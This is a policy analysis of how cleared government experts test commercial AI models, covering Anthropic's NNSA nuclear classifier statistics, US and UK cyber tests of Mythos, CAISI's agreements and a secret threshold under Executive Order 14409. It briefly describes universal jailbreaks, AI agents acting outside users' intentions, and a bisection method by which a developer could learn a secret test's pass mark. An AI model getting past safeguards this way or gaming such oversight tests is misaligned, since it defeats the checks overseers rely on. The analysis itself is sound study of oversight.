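The two sides settled on synthetic prompts, invented messages that imitate what users might write. NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases from them, some concerning and some harmless. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two sides repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number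 of prompts at more than 300.

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2%, and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the misses as harmless conversations labelled harmful, but Axios later corrected the story. The difference matters because a miss may let an attacker get help, while a false alarm takes up staff time and puts an innocent user under suspicion.

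The accuracy figure is less informative than the other two because it depends on the share of prompts that were harmful. Anthropic did not publish that share, but it can be calculated from the percentages it did publish. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and made no other errors, so an overall error rate of 3.8% means that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. For example, a set of 231 harmful and 85 harmless prompts, with 12 of the harmful ones missed, reproduces all three published percentages.

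Harmful conversations are surely far rarer than that among Claude's users. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate but would miss every harmful conversation.

If the 231 harmful prompts were a random sample of harmful conversations, the reconstructed counts would give a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97% for the detection rate. Even if chance were the only source of error, the classifier might miss anywhere from about one harmful conversation in 33 to one in 11.

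The test produced no false positives on 85 harmless prompts, which is too few to show that the false-positive rate is very low. If the true rate were 3.5%, a test of this size would still produce no false positives about one time in twenty, so the result can rule out rates above roughly 3.5% but not lower ones. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, Anthropic would have needed about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false positives.

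Even these ranges are probably too narrow. Prompts generated from the same examples tend to resemble one another, so 300 of them contain less information than 300 messages from unconnected people. Anthropic also adjusted the classifier between rounds. If the final score came from prompts already used for those adjustments, it will overstate the classifier's performance. The announcement doesn't specify whether the last round used new prompts. Anthropic called the testing preliminary.

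### False alarms when harm is rare

A small error rate can produce many errors. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic screens a million conversations and ten of them are real attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon. With a detection rate of 94.8%, the classifier should catch nine or ten of them. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags the other 999,990.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flagged conversations that are real attempts |
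|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 35,000 | About 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 10 | About 1 in 2 |

The last column comes from the formula for the share of flags that are real, *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. When *b* is tiny, *f* has to be tiny too, or most flags will be false alarms. Improving *d* from 95% to 100% would hardly change the table.

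The first row is too pessimistic, though, because most people ask Claude about things like code or recipes, which a nuclear classifier has little reason to flag. The harmless prompts in the test were presumably about nuclear subjects, so the 3.5% limit applies only to conversations about those subjects. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 touches on a nuclear subject and all the false alarms come from these. A 3.5% rate would then produce about 35 false alarms per million conversations. Roughly one flag in five would be real, and a small team could read all the flagged conversations in a day.

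Anthropic's published figures are therefore compatible with both a very useful tool and one that overwhelms its users with false alarms. The false-alarm rate on real traffic would show which it is, but Anthropic did not include that rate in its announcement.

### What happened with real users

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It reported that real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones but that the classifier still performed well. As evidence, it gave one example of the classifier failing and one of it succeeding.

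When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. In the illustration above, if the news led ten times as many people to discuss nuclear subjects, false alarms would rise from 35 to 350 with no increase in attackers. The error rate probably rose too, because the synthetic prompts were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and many real conversations are neither.

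Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With that extra context, it correctly classified them as harmless talk about current events. Following a sensitive filter with a more careful one is a sensible way to deal with rare harms.

NNSA chose the indicators and checked the labels on the synthetic prompts, but in the second step Anthropic decided which real flagged conversations were benign. That judgment is easy when someone is discussing the news, but harder with a technical exchange like the advice about cooling hushglass in sand, which the uncleared team wrongly dismissed. Anthropic describes no procedure for referring doubtful conversations to NNSA, and its duty to protect user data would complicate one.

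The success was an accidental blind test. Some of Anthropic's red teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged the prompts. The red teamers did not know about the classifier, so they could not have tailored their prompts to it. However, Anthropic did not say how many prompts there were, and prompts meant to look alarming are probably easier to catch than those of an attacker who wants to avoid attention.

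The detection rate among real users is very hard to measure, because a conversation that the classifier misses looks like any other unflagged conversation. Finding the misses would mean reading unflagged conversations, nearly two million for each miss at the rates in the illustration.

### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders learn from this that NNSA has indicators of nuclear misuse it is willing to share with a company, and that Anthropic's classifier mostly agreed with NNSA's labels on invented prompts. The second fact is valuable because a company working alone could only have compared its classifier with its own guesses about which questions are dangerous.

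The classifier could agree with NNSA and still miss dangerous conversations. NNSA supplied the indicators and the example prompts, and it also checked the results. If it had overlooked a route to a weapon, that route would be missing from both the list of indicators and the test, and the classifier would still have scored 94.8%. A better check of whether the list is complete would use prompts from cleared experts who had no part in drawing it up, perhaps in an allied government.

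The red-teaming findings are still not public, so outsiders do not know whether Claude ever gave a tester useful help, how serious NNSA judged any such help to be, or which hazards it considered and rejected. NNSA may have helped to build a classifier because it found something worrying, or because it found the models weak and wanted to prepare for stronger ones. Anthropic's continued release of models does not show that the results were good, because Anthropic describes the cooperation as voluntary and mentions no power for NNSA to stop a release.

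A sceptic might object that the tests could not have found much. Anthropic lists the sources of Claude's training data in general terms, such as the public internet and data from third parties, and classified files are not among them. On this view, a clean result would show only that Claude did not know what it had never been taught, and would be little evidence of how thorough NNSA's questions were.

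The Livermore experiment partly answers this objection because it suggests that a model can be dangerous without secret training data. It might combine public facts in a way that only a cleared expert would recognise as correct. However, the sceptic is right that a clean result soon goes out of date. A 2024 model's failure to combine the facts is poor evidence about a 2026 model that reasons much better, even if both learned from similar data. NNSA would have to repeat the tests on each important new model.

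Anthropic's public reports contain little about later nuclear tests. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers radiological and nuclear risks in less than a page, compared with about twelve pages for the biological evaluations.

### Other developers and the 2026 disputes

Anthropic hoped other companies would copy the approach and said it would share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. Neither the announcement nor the press reports about it name a company that implemented it, so there is no good evidence that the approach spread.

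To build its own version, a company would need access to the indicators, and NNSA controls who may see them. The company would also have to measure the errors again on its own traffic, since its users may ask about different things. The method does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot see conversations on other people's computers.

A dispute over military use put the cooperation at risk in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) reports that agencies had six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson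 told Salem that the Department of Energy was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

The order could threaten safety testing without mentioning it, because NNSA has to run Claude to question it. Other parts of the government worked with Anthropic on tests of a newer model, Mythos. In June, Business Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the company and US intelligence agencies had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems. It also cited a *New York Times* story that the National Security Agency had since lost access to the model amid the dispute. These were cyber tests, so they are not evidence that the nuclear work continued.

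Anthropic's documents do not establish whether NNSA has stopped testing its models. A page about a newer partnership with the Department of Energy lists developing the classifier among "past projects", but this may mean only that the two sides had finished building it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has headings for chemical and biological risks but none for nuclear ones. NNSA may still be testing, however, because the results of a classified test might never appear in a public document.

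Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA's help, since it has the software and the list of indicators, but it would need cleared experts to tell it which new indicators to add. The list came from a year of tests on models such as Claude 3 Sonnet, and a stronger model might help with steps that those models could not.

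## What arrangements bring cleared experts and AI developers together?

Anthropic's work with NNSA is one of several arrangements that apply government secrets to commercial AI models. Many of the other US arrangements involve a small civilian testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a research body in the science ministry, does similar work and has close ties to the intelligence services.

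The arrangements differ mainly in what passes between people with clearances and people without. It may be the model itself, a test score, a written statement, an employee, or just a yes or no. That choice affects what the developer can fix afterwards and which secrets might leak.

### Sending the model to the secrets

A developer can put a copy of its model inside a secure facility, as Anthropic did with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) for tests that used secret questions. In 2026, US intelligence agencies tested Anthropic's Mythos on sensitive government computer systems. The secret information in those tests concerned the systems being targeted.

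The two public accounts of the results disagree. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had already told an open hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The difference matters for hazard analysis because OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example, requires a model to attack hardened systems, not merely find their flaws. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

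If some of the developer's own staff have clearances, they can read the transcripts of such a test, see exactly where the model succeeded, and help design safeguards. Otherwise the company learns only what the agency is willing to pass on.

Both sides also risk leaks. The model's weights, the company's most valuable trade secret, may end up on computers the company does not control. The government's secrets can leak through the transcripts or through people who hear about the results. Any foreign intelligence service could learn from Warner's remark that a commercial model had gotten into American classified systems, or at least found weaknesses in them.

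### Letting cleared experts write or mark the test

Government specialists can instead turn what they know into test questions and give the developer a score. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some were private benchmarks that CAISI, NIST's testing centre, had built with universities and other federal agencies. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so the centre could run them on its own computers without showing DeepSeek the questions. To test a model that only its developer can run, the centre would have to send the questions to the company's servers unless the company handed over a copy of the model.

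NIST's announcement does not establish that any of the private questions drew on classified work, and some private tests don't need it. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the NIST centre. Experts chose the questions and reviewers with PhDs checked them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, while the best answered about 67%. The company withholds the questions because models can learn the answers to widely distributed tests. Readers of the scores therefore can't examine the questions, as with a classified test, although the reason for withholding them is different.

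A single score can alert a developer to a problem but does little to help fix it. Separate scores for each topic would help more, but as with the hushglass questions, the number on each topic would reveal which stage the government considers difficult.

Cleared experts can also mark answers to questions that someone else has written. This saves them from disclosing their own questions, but marking an individual answer may confirm that a technical claim is true, and US rules forbid such confirmation in nuclear matters. Giving the developer only an average mark for many answers is safer, provided the developer can't keep resubmitting slightly different sets and comparing the averages.

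### Passing on a statement

NNSA could make its list of nuclear risk indicators specific enough for Anthropic's classifier partly because it controlled who saw the list. Public statements are usually much vaguer. In October 2026, NSA joined NIST's centre and other agencies in publishing ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intentions during training or testing (NSA, 2026). Any developer can follow this advice, but it doesn't describe what a particular weapons programme lacks.

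Reports of flaws in a model's safeguards can be specific without revealing weapons secrets. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, describes biosecurity red teaming by the British institute with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of dangerous requests. A company can reproduce and block a jailbreak without knowing which of those requests would most help an attacker.

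A written statement works well for reporting weaknesses in safeguards, but it is much less suited to explaining why a danger threshold is wrong, because the explanation may itself be classified.

### Giving some employees clearances

A developer can also have its own cleared experts. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory for scientists from three nuclear weapons laboratories to use. The planned uses included nuclear security, and OpenAI said that its own security-cleared researchers would advise on safety. The company had also appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, to its board in June 2024.

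An employee with a clearance can read a classified annex and notice a gap in the company's hazard list, but she then has to get the gap filled without explaining it. If she asks the hushglass team to write thirty more questions about cooling, her colleagues will guess why. Asking for more questions about everything keeps the secret but wastes much of their time. Her managers have to trust her advice, and they can't ask a second employee to check it unless that person also has access.

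Companies cannot grant these clearances. A US agency has to sponsor them, normally because the company does classified work for the government, and the agency can withdraw access. The government must therefore approve anyone who checks its evidence on a company's behalf.

Officials can also brief companies or negotiate with them privately. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that the companies were offering ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts. Such talks may give a developer an early warning that it could not get from public sources. They also let commercial interests influence the measures before outsiders see them.

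### Returning only a verdict

The state could keep its questions, evidence and reasoning secret and tell the developer only whether permission is granted or refused. Britain decided against giving its AI Safety Institute this role. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute does not declare systems safe or take responsibility for release decisions, and its evaluations are not pass/fail tests.

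In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled them for all customers to comply. The government told Anthropic little beyond the order itself. It had flagged a possible security issue, but the company disputed that the issue justified the order. The administration also delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer found that NIST's testers had apparently examined Anthropic's model only days before it went offline, and that their work had little influence on the decision.

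A developer that is told only the government's conclusion can obey or dispute it, but can't use it to find the fault in its model. Outsiders can still compare the model with others. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and business leaders asked the administration to lift the order on Anthropic, and wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This is a reasonable argument if the government was worried about abilities that other models also have. It would not address the government's concern if officials had seen Mythos do something that nobody outside government knew about.

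Verdicts leak less information than the other methods, but they still leak some. Suppose a secret test has a pass mark between 0 and 100, and a developer can submit versions of a model whose scores it already knows. If it always submits a version that scores in the middle of the remaining range, each verdict halves that range. After seven verdicts, the range is less than one point wide (100/2⁷ ≈ 0.8). A real developer would learn more slowly because it would not know its models' scores and would submit only a few models a year.

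### What the American agreements allow

NIST's testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and had renamed it again by October 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The centre reached its first agreements with developers in August 2024 (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements are not legally binding, so either company could stop cooperating.

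Because the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a civilian measurement centre, had few weapons specialists of its own, it convened the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included NSA, the Pentagon's AI office, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the federal cybersecurity agency and the National Institutes of Health. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced that it was one of the ten (PNNL, 2024). The members agreed to develop benchmarks and carry out joint risk assessments and red teaming in fields including nuclear, chemical and biological security and cybersecurity.

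In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. It also said that evaluators from other parts of the government could take part and regularly gave feedback through TRAINS.

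The agreements also "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models will be tested there, which goes further than NIST did, because an agreement can allow classified tests that never take place.

| Arrangement | What it allows | What the public record confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Access before and after release; feedback on safety improvements | The US and British testers found weaknesses and worked with both companies to fix them |
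| TRAINS, November 2024 | Joint benchmarks, risk assessments and red teaming | More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, and evaluators gave regular feedback |
| Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Tests before and after release, including in classified environments | The companies signed; NIST's announcement describes no classified test under the new terms |

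The figure of 40 evaluations is not evidence that classified testing is routine. NIST published it on the day it announced the new agreements, so it counts work done before they could have had any effect. NIST did not break the total down by subject or by use of a classified network, and the number of evaluations that included questions from cleared experts cannot be determined from the total.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a description from November 2026, states that the centre is to lead "unclassified" evaluations and coordinate with defence, energy and intelligence bodies. This suggests that other agencies run most of the classified tests. The description lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks the centre will concentrate on. It does not mention nuclear weapons, perhaps because the Energy Department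 already has the people and secure computers for that work.

The centre has also looked for ways to keep test material confidential without moving everything into a secure building. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 it began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on methods for evaluating AI systems while protecting the data involved. If the methods work, a tester might be able to question a company's model without seeing its weights and without the company seeing the questions. Putting Restricted Data on a company's servers would still require the government's permission, however good the technology was.

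National laboratories also work with developers directly. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a plan to study whether an AI model could help experts and novices with harmless laboratory tasks that stood in for more dangerous ones. The design resembles the later trial by Hong and colleagues. A weapons laboratory can add to such a study because its staff know the dangerous work. They can judge which harmless tasks resemble it, and they don't have to tell the participants why they chose them.

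Many other laboratory partnerships have little to do with hazards. In early 2025, for example, scientists from several national laboratories tried out AI models at an Energy Department event called the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam. They tested Claude on research problems from their own fields, mostly to see how useful it was. A developer's many partnerships with the laboratories are therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked its models for weapons risks.

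### Britain's institute and its tests of Mythos

The British government founded its institute partly on the argument, made in 2023, that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these require "very sensitive knowledge". It planned for the institute to draw on specialists from the defence and intelligence community and to borrow staff from companies.

The institute's leaders include people from both intelligence and AI companies. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was GCHQ's chief AI officer, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a governance team at OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The institute also reported that its advisory board has included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. It works closely with defence science agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps organisations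 defend their networks, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. Its staff had also run exercises and briefings with national security officials. These let intelligence staff tell the testers what attackers are trying to do, and let the testers explain what the next models may make possible. According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI gave its testers private tools and details of how their safeguards work. How much classified information goes into any particular test is not public.

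The UK AI Security Institute's work on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how much a body with these connections can publish. For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute first used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

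They then tried the model on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack on a second network, Cooling Tower, which represented industrial control systems. The testers pointed out that it got stuck on that network's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

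A month later the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of progress, because with only ten attempts for each version, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence, since no model had completed it before.

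The institute acknowledged that the networks in its April evaluation had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had gained access, but they couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The British and American tests of Mythos show how secrecy limits what the public can learn about such tests. The British testers used invented networks, so they could publish the number of steps, the success rates and the flaws in the design. The American agencies used real government systems, whose defences were presumably much closer to those of an important target. The American test was therefore more relevant to a state-grade attack, but the public knows about it from an unnamed official and a senator, who disagree about what happened.

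The British institute's findings also appear in the documents that developers publish about their models. According to Transformer, by July 2026 OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies could not mention or chose to leave out. It also had a smaller budget, about $15 million in 2026, some of it a loan, compared with £66 million a year for the British institute.

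### When the tester is also a customer

The agencies that know most about attackers often want to use the models they help assess. In August 2026 NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was seeking "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. NSA's talks with developers concerned the voluntary testing programme under Executive Order 14409, but Kosiba also wanted to acquire and use the technology faster. He did not confirm whether any developer had given NSA a model before its public release.

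NSA shares its chief with US Cyber Command, which carries out military cyber operations. By May 2026 the two had a joint task force to get commercial AI models onto their most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which cites Politico. A former deputy commander told Politico that such tools were becoming essential for attack as well as defence. Parts of NSA had access to Mythos 5 until June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*.

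These interests could bias an assessment in either direction. An agency that relies on a model has a reason to play down its dangers, since a serious warning might lead to the model's withdrawal. An agency that wants to keep a model away from foreign rivals has a reason to exaggerate them. An agency might also conceal a model's best method of attack in order to use it, as it does with software flaws. No public evidence shows that NSA has distorted an evaluation in any of these ways, but a reader who can't see the evidence behind an assessment doesn't know which bias to correct for.

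Developers depend on the government as well. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, the Pentagon announced agreements in spring 2026 to run seven AI companies' products on its classified networks, and Anthropic, then in dispute with the Pentagon, was not one of the seven. A company in that position may hesitate to challenge an agency's secret finding, since the agency or its close partners may also decide on contracts and clearances. Government testers have the opposite worry under voluntary agreements, because a developer that dislikes their findings can withdraw.

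Few people understand both a weapons field and modern AI, and a new recruit usually has to wait months for a clearance. Because cleared experts are scarce, the same small group may end up writing the questions, marking the answers and advising on the result, much as NNSA both supplied the indicators for Anthropic's classifier and checked its results.

The agencies still have a good case for the arrangement. Their knowledge comes from the same work that creates the conflict of interest. Someone who breaks into foreign networks, or defends American ones, knows which published obstacles are real. If the agency moved her into a separate testing office with no operational duties, her knowledge of software flaws would be out of date within a few years. An agency that protects government systems also has a strong reason to find out what a model can do, since its own networks may be among the first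 targets. The UK government also saw an advantage in evaluators who, unlike a company's own testers, were independent of commercial pressure.

These arguments support the agencies' competence more than their openness. An NSA analyst may judge a model's danger accurately and still have orders not to report it. Her skill is a good reason to include her in the test, but not to let the NSA alone decide what the developer and the public hear about it.

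A civilian centre can provide some separation by bringing in cleared experts for a test and then writing the findings itself, since it has no cyber operations to protect. CAISI was meant to work roughly like this, but its position weakened during 2026. The White House had it stop publishing its assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that a national security memo in June mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left CAISI out. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials as saying that by November CAISI had no permanent director and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

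Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy and executive discretion. He thought decisions with such large public consequences needed a public explanation. Others thought the new reporting line could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. They may be right about the budget, but a centre whose staff answer to the White House is less able to publish findings it dislikes.

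Civilian testers also have conflicts of interest, because they need people who understand the most advanced models, and most of those people have worked for the companies that build them. CAISI's head of AI safety came from OpenAI, and its first director later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director after four days. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. If CAISI excluded everyone who had worked for these companies, it would have few people able to do the job.

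Britain's institute is at least as close to the intelligence services as CAISI, and may be closer because a former GCHQ official runs it. As a safeguard, it describes many of its tests in enough detail for others to criticise them. Anyone who doubts its results on Mythos Preview can build a similar network and run a model against it, but there is no such test for checking Senator Warner's claims.

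## What can outsiders check when the benchmark and its threshold are secret?

In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to build a secret test of how well AI models can hack, with a secret threshold above which a model gets special treatment. In December, the NSA and two other agencies warned that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, but the agencies did not disclose which cryptography or how serious the weaknesses were. Outsiders could read the rules for the test and the warning, but could not see the test questions or the weaknesses.

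### The rules in Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Its text is public, and section 3 contains the rules for testing models. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the system. CISA helps defend civilian networks. NIST, which houses the civilian testing centre CAISI, has only a consulting role, and the order never mentions CAISI.

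Under clause (a), the agencies must develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The clause then gives "such a determination" to the director of NSA. This wording is ambiguous because the clause has only mentioned determining the threshold. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien take it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The director must consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House, but none has a veto.

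Clause (a) also provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Officials could comply by sharing a full report or by deciding that it is not appropriate to share anything. The mention of researchers is the only part of section 3 that might let an independent academic see a result.

Clause (b) requires a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and work with the government to choose those partners. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only three. Theo Bearman, a researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, warned that outside evaluators already struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time that companies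 give them. He also expected agencies to use the model for defence during the same 30 days.

Clause (c) bars reading section 3 of Executive Order 14409 as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but it does not limit the government's other powers. In the same month, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. A developer can therefore decline the test and still face an order about its model. It also cannot use the executive order to challenge a designation in court, because section 5 rules out any enforceable rights.

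The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, says the system could leave gaps if major developers don't take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the reviews are too short. Outsiders would have difficulty checking for any of these problems. The criteria are classified, and NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies when he said in August that the agency wanted access to all models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

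### From the June halt to December

Public testing shrank as the government set up the secret system. Within days of the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. White House officials also had CAISI take down its May announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI. CAISI kept testing models privately. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the centre's power.

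In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that a White House official said in early August that the agencies had finished the framework by the deadline and were discussing next steps. The reason officials gave for the halt should have lapsed around then. By October the renamed centre, CAISSI, was contributing to public work, including the DualChem chemistry benchmark and advice on incidents involving AI agents. However, Scale AI published the DualChem scores, and the advice does not assess any model, so neither publication shows whether the centre may publish its own assessments again.

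Outsiders know that the new system is voluntary, that it covers cyber capabilities, and that officials consider the framework complete, but they do not know the threshold. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the lack of a public definition of a covered model and of explicit criteria for trusted partners.

On 4 October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its report is due by 1 February 2027, so its review was still under way in December. According to MeriTalk (2026), the force's head, Jay Clayton, told an interviewer that one priority was a system for companies to report incidents, and the force was considering making these reports mandatory.

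Incident reports could give outsiders some evidence about the secret threshold. If a model that NSA had not designated as covered later carried out a serious attack, people who knew about both the attack and NSA's decision could reasonably ask whether the threshold was too high or the tests had missed something. Clayton is also director of national intelligence and oversees the intelligence agencies, including NSA, so his review is not an outside check.

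### What a developer can infer from its designation

If NSA tells a developer that its model is covered, the developer learns that the model reached a secret threshold on secret tests, but not which ability took it over the threshold, how far over it went, or whether a new safeguard would change the result. The label also does not mean that the model is too dangerous to release. Under Section 2 of the order, agencies are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models for their own defence, where appropriate.

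A model that is not covered scored below the threshold. It may have scored only slightly below, or the testers may have failed to elicit its full ability in the time they had. The threshold may also be so high that some dangerous models score below it.

How much either answer should change the developer's mind depends on *s*, the share of dangerous models that the test labels "covered", and *f*, the share of safe models that it labels "covered". If the developer starts with a probability *p* that its model is dangerous, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*) if the model is covered, and *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)) if it is not. The table applies these formulas to three invented tests, with *p* = 30%.

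| Invented test | Dangerous models labelled covered (*s*) | Safe models labelled covered (*f*) | Chance of danger if covered | Chance of danger if not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| Mediocre | 50% | 10% | 68% | 19% |
| Very high threshold | 10% | 1% | 81% | 28% |

A "covered" label means almost the same thing on the sensitive test as on the one with a very high threshold. But a "not covered" label lowers the developer's estimate from 30% to 2% on the sensitive test, and only to 28% on the other. A developer that wants to cite the result in a safety case needs to know which kind of test its model took, and the process that would show this is classified.

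In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) presumes that participating companies will learn their models' scores, but thinks developers without clearances may not. In that case, a company could have a few cleared employees who know why its model is covered and a safety team that doesn't.

The public knows even less. If nobody announces that a new model is covered, the developer may never have submitted it, NSA may still be testing it, the model may have fallen short of the threshold, or it may be covered without public disclosure. A month's delay before release would be only a weak clue, because companies delay releases for many reasons. OpenAI's own Critical threshold for cyber capabilities is vague in places, but its definition is public, so anyone can argue about whether a model meets it.

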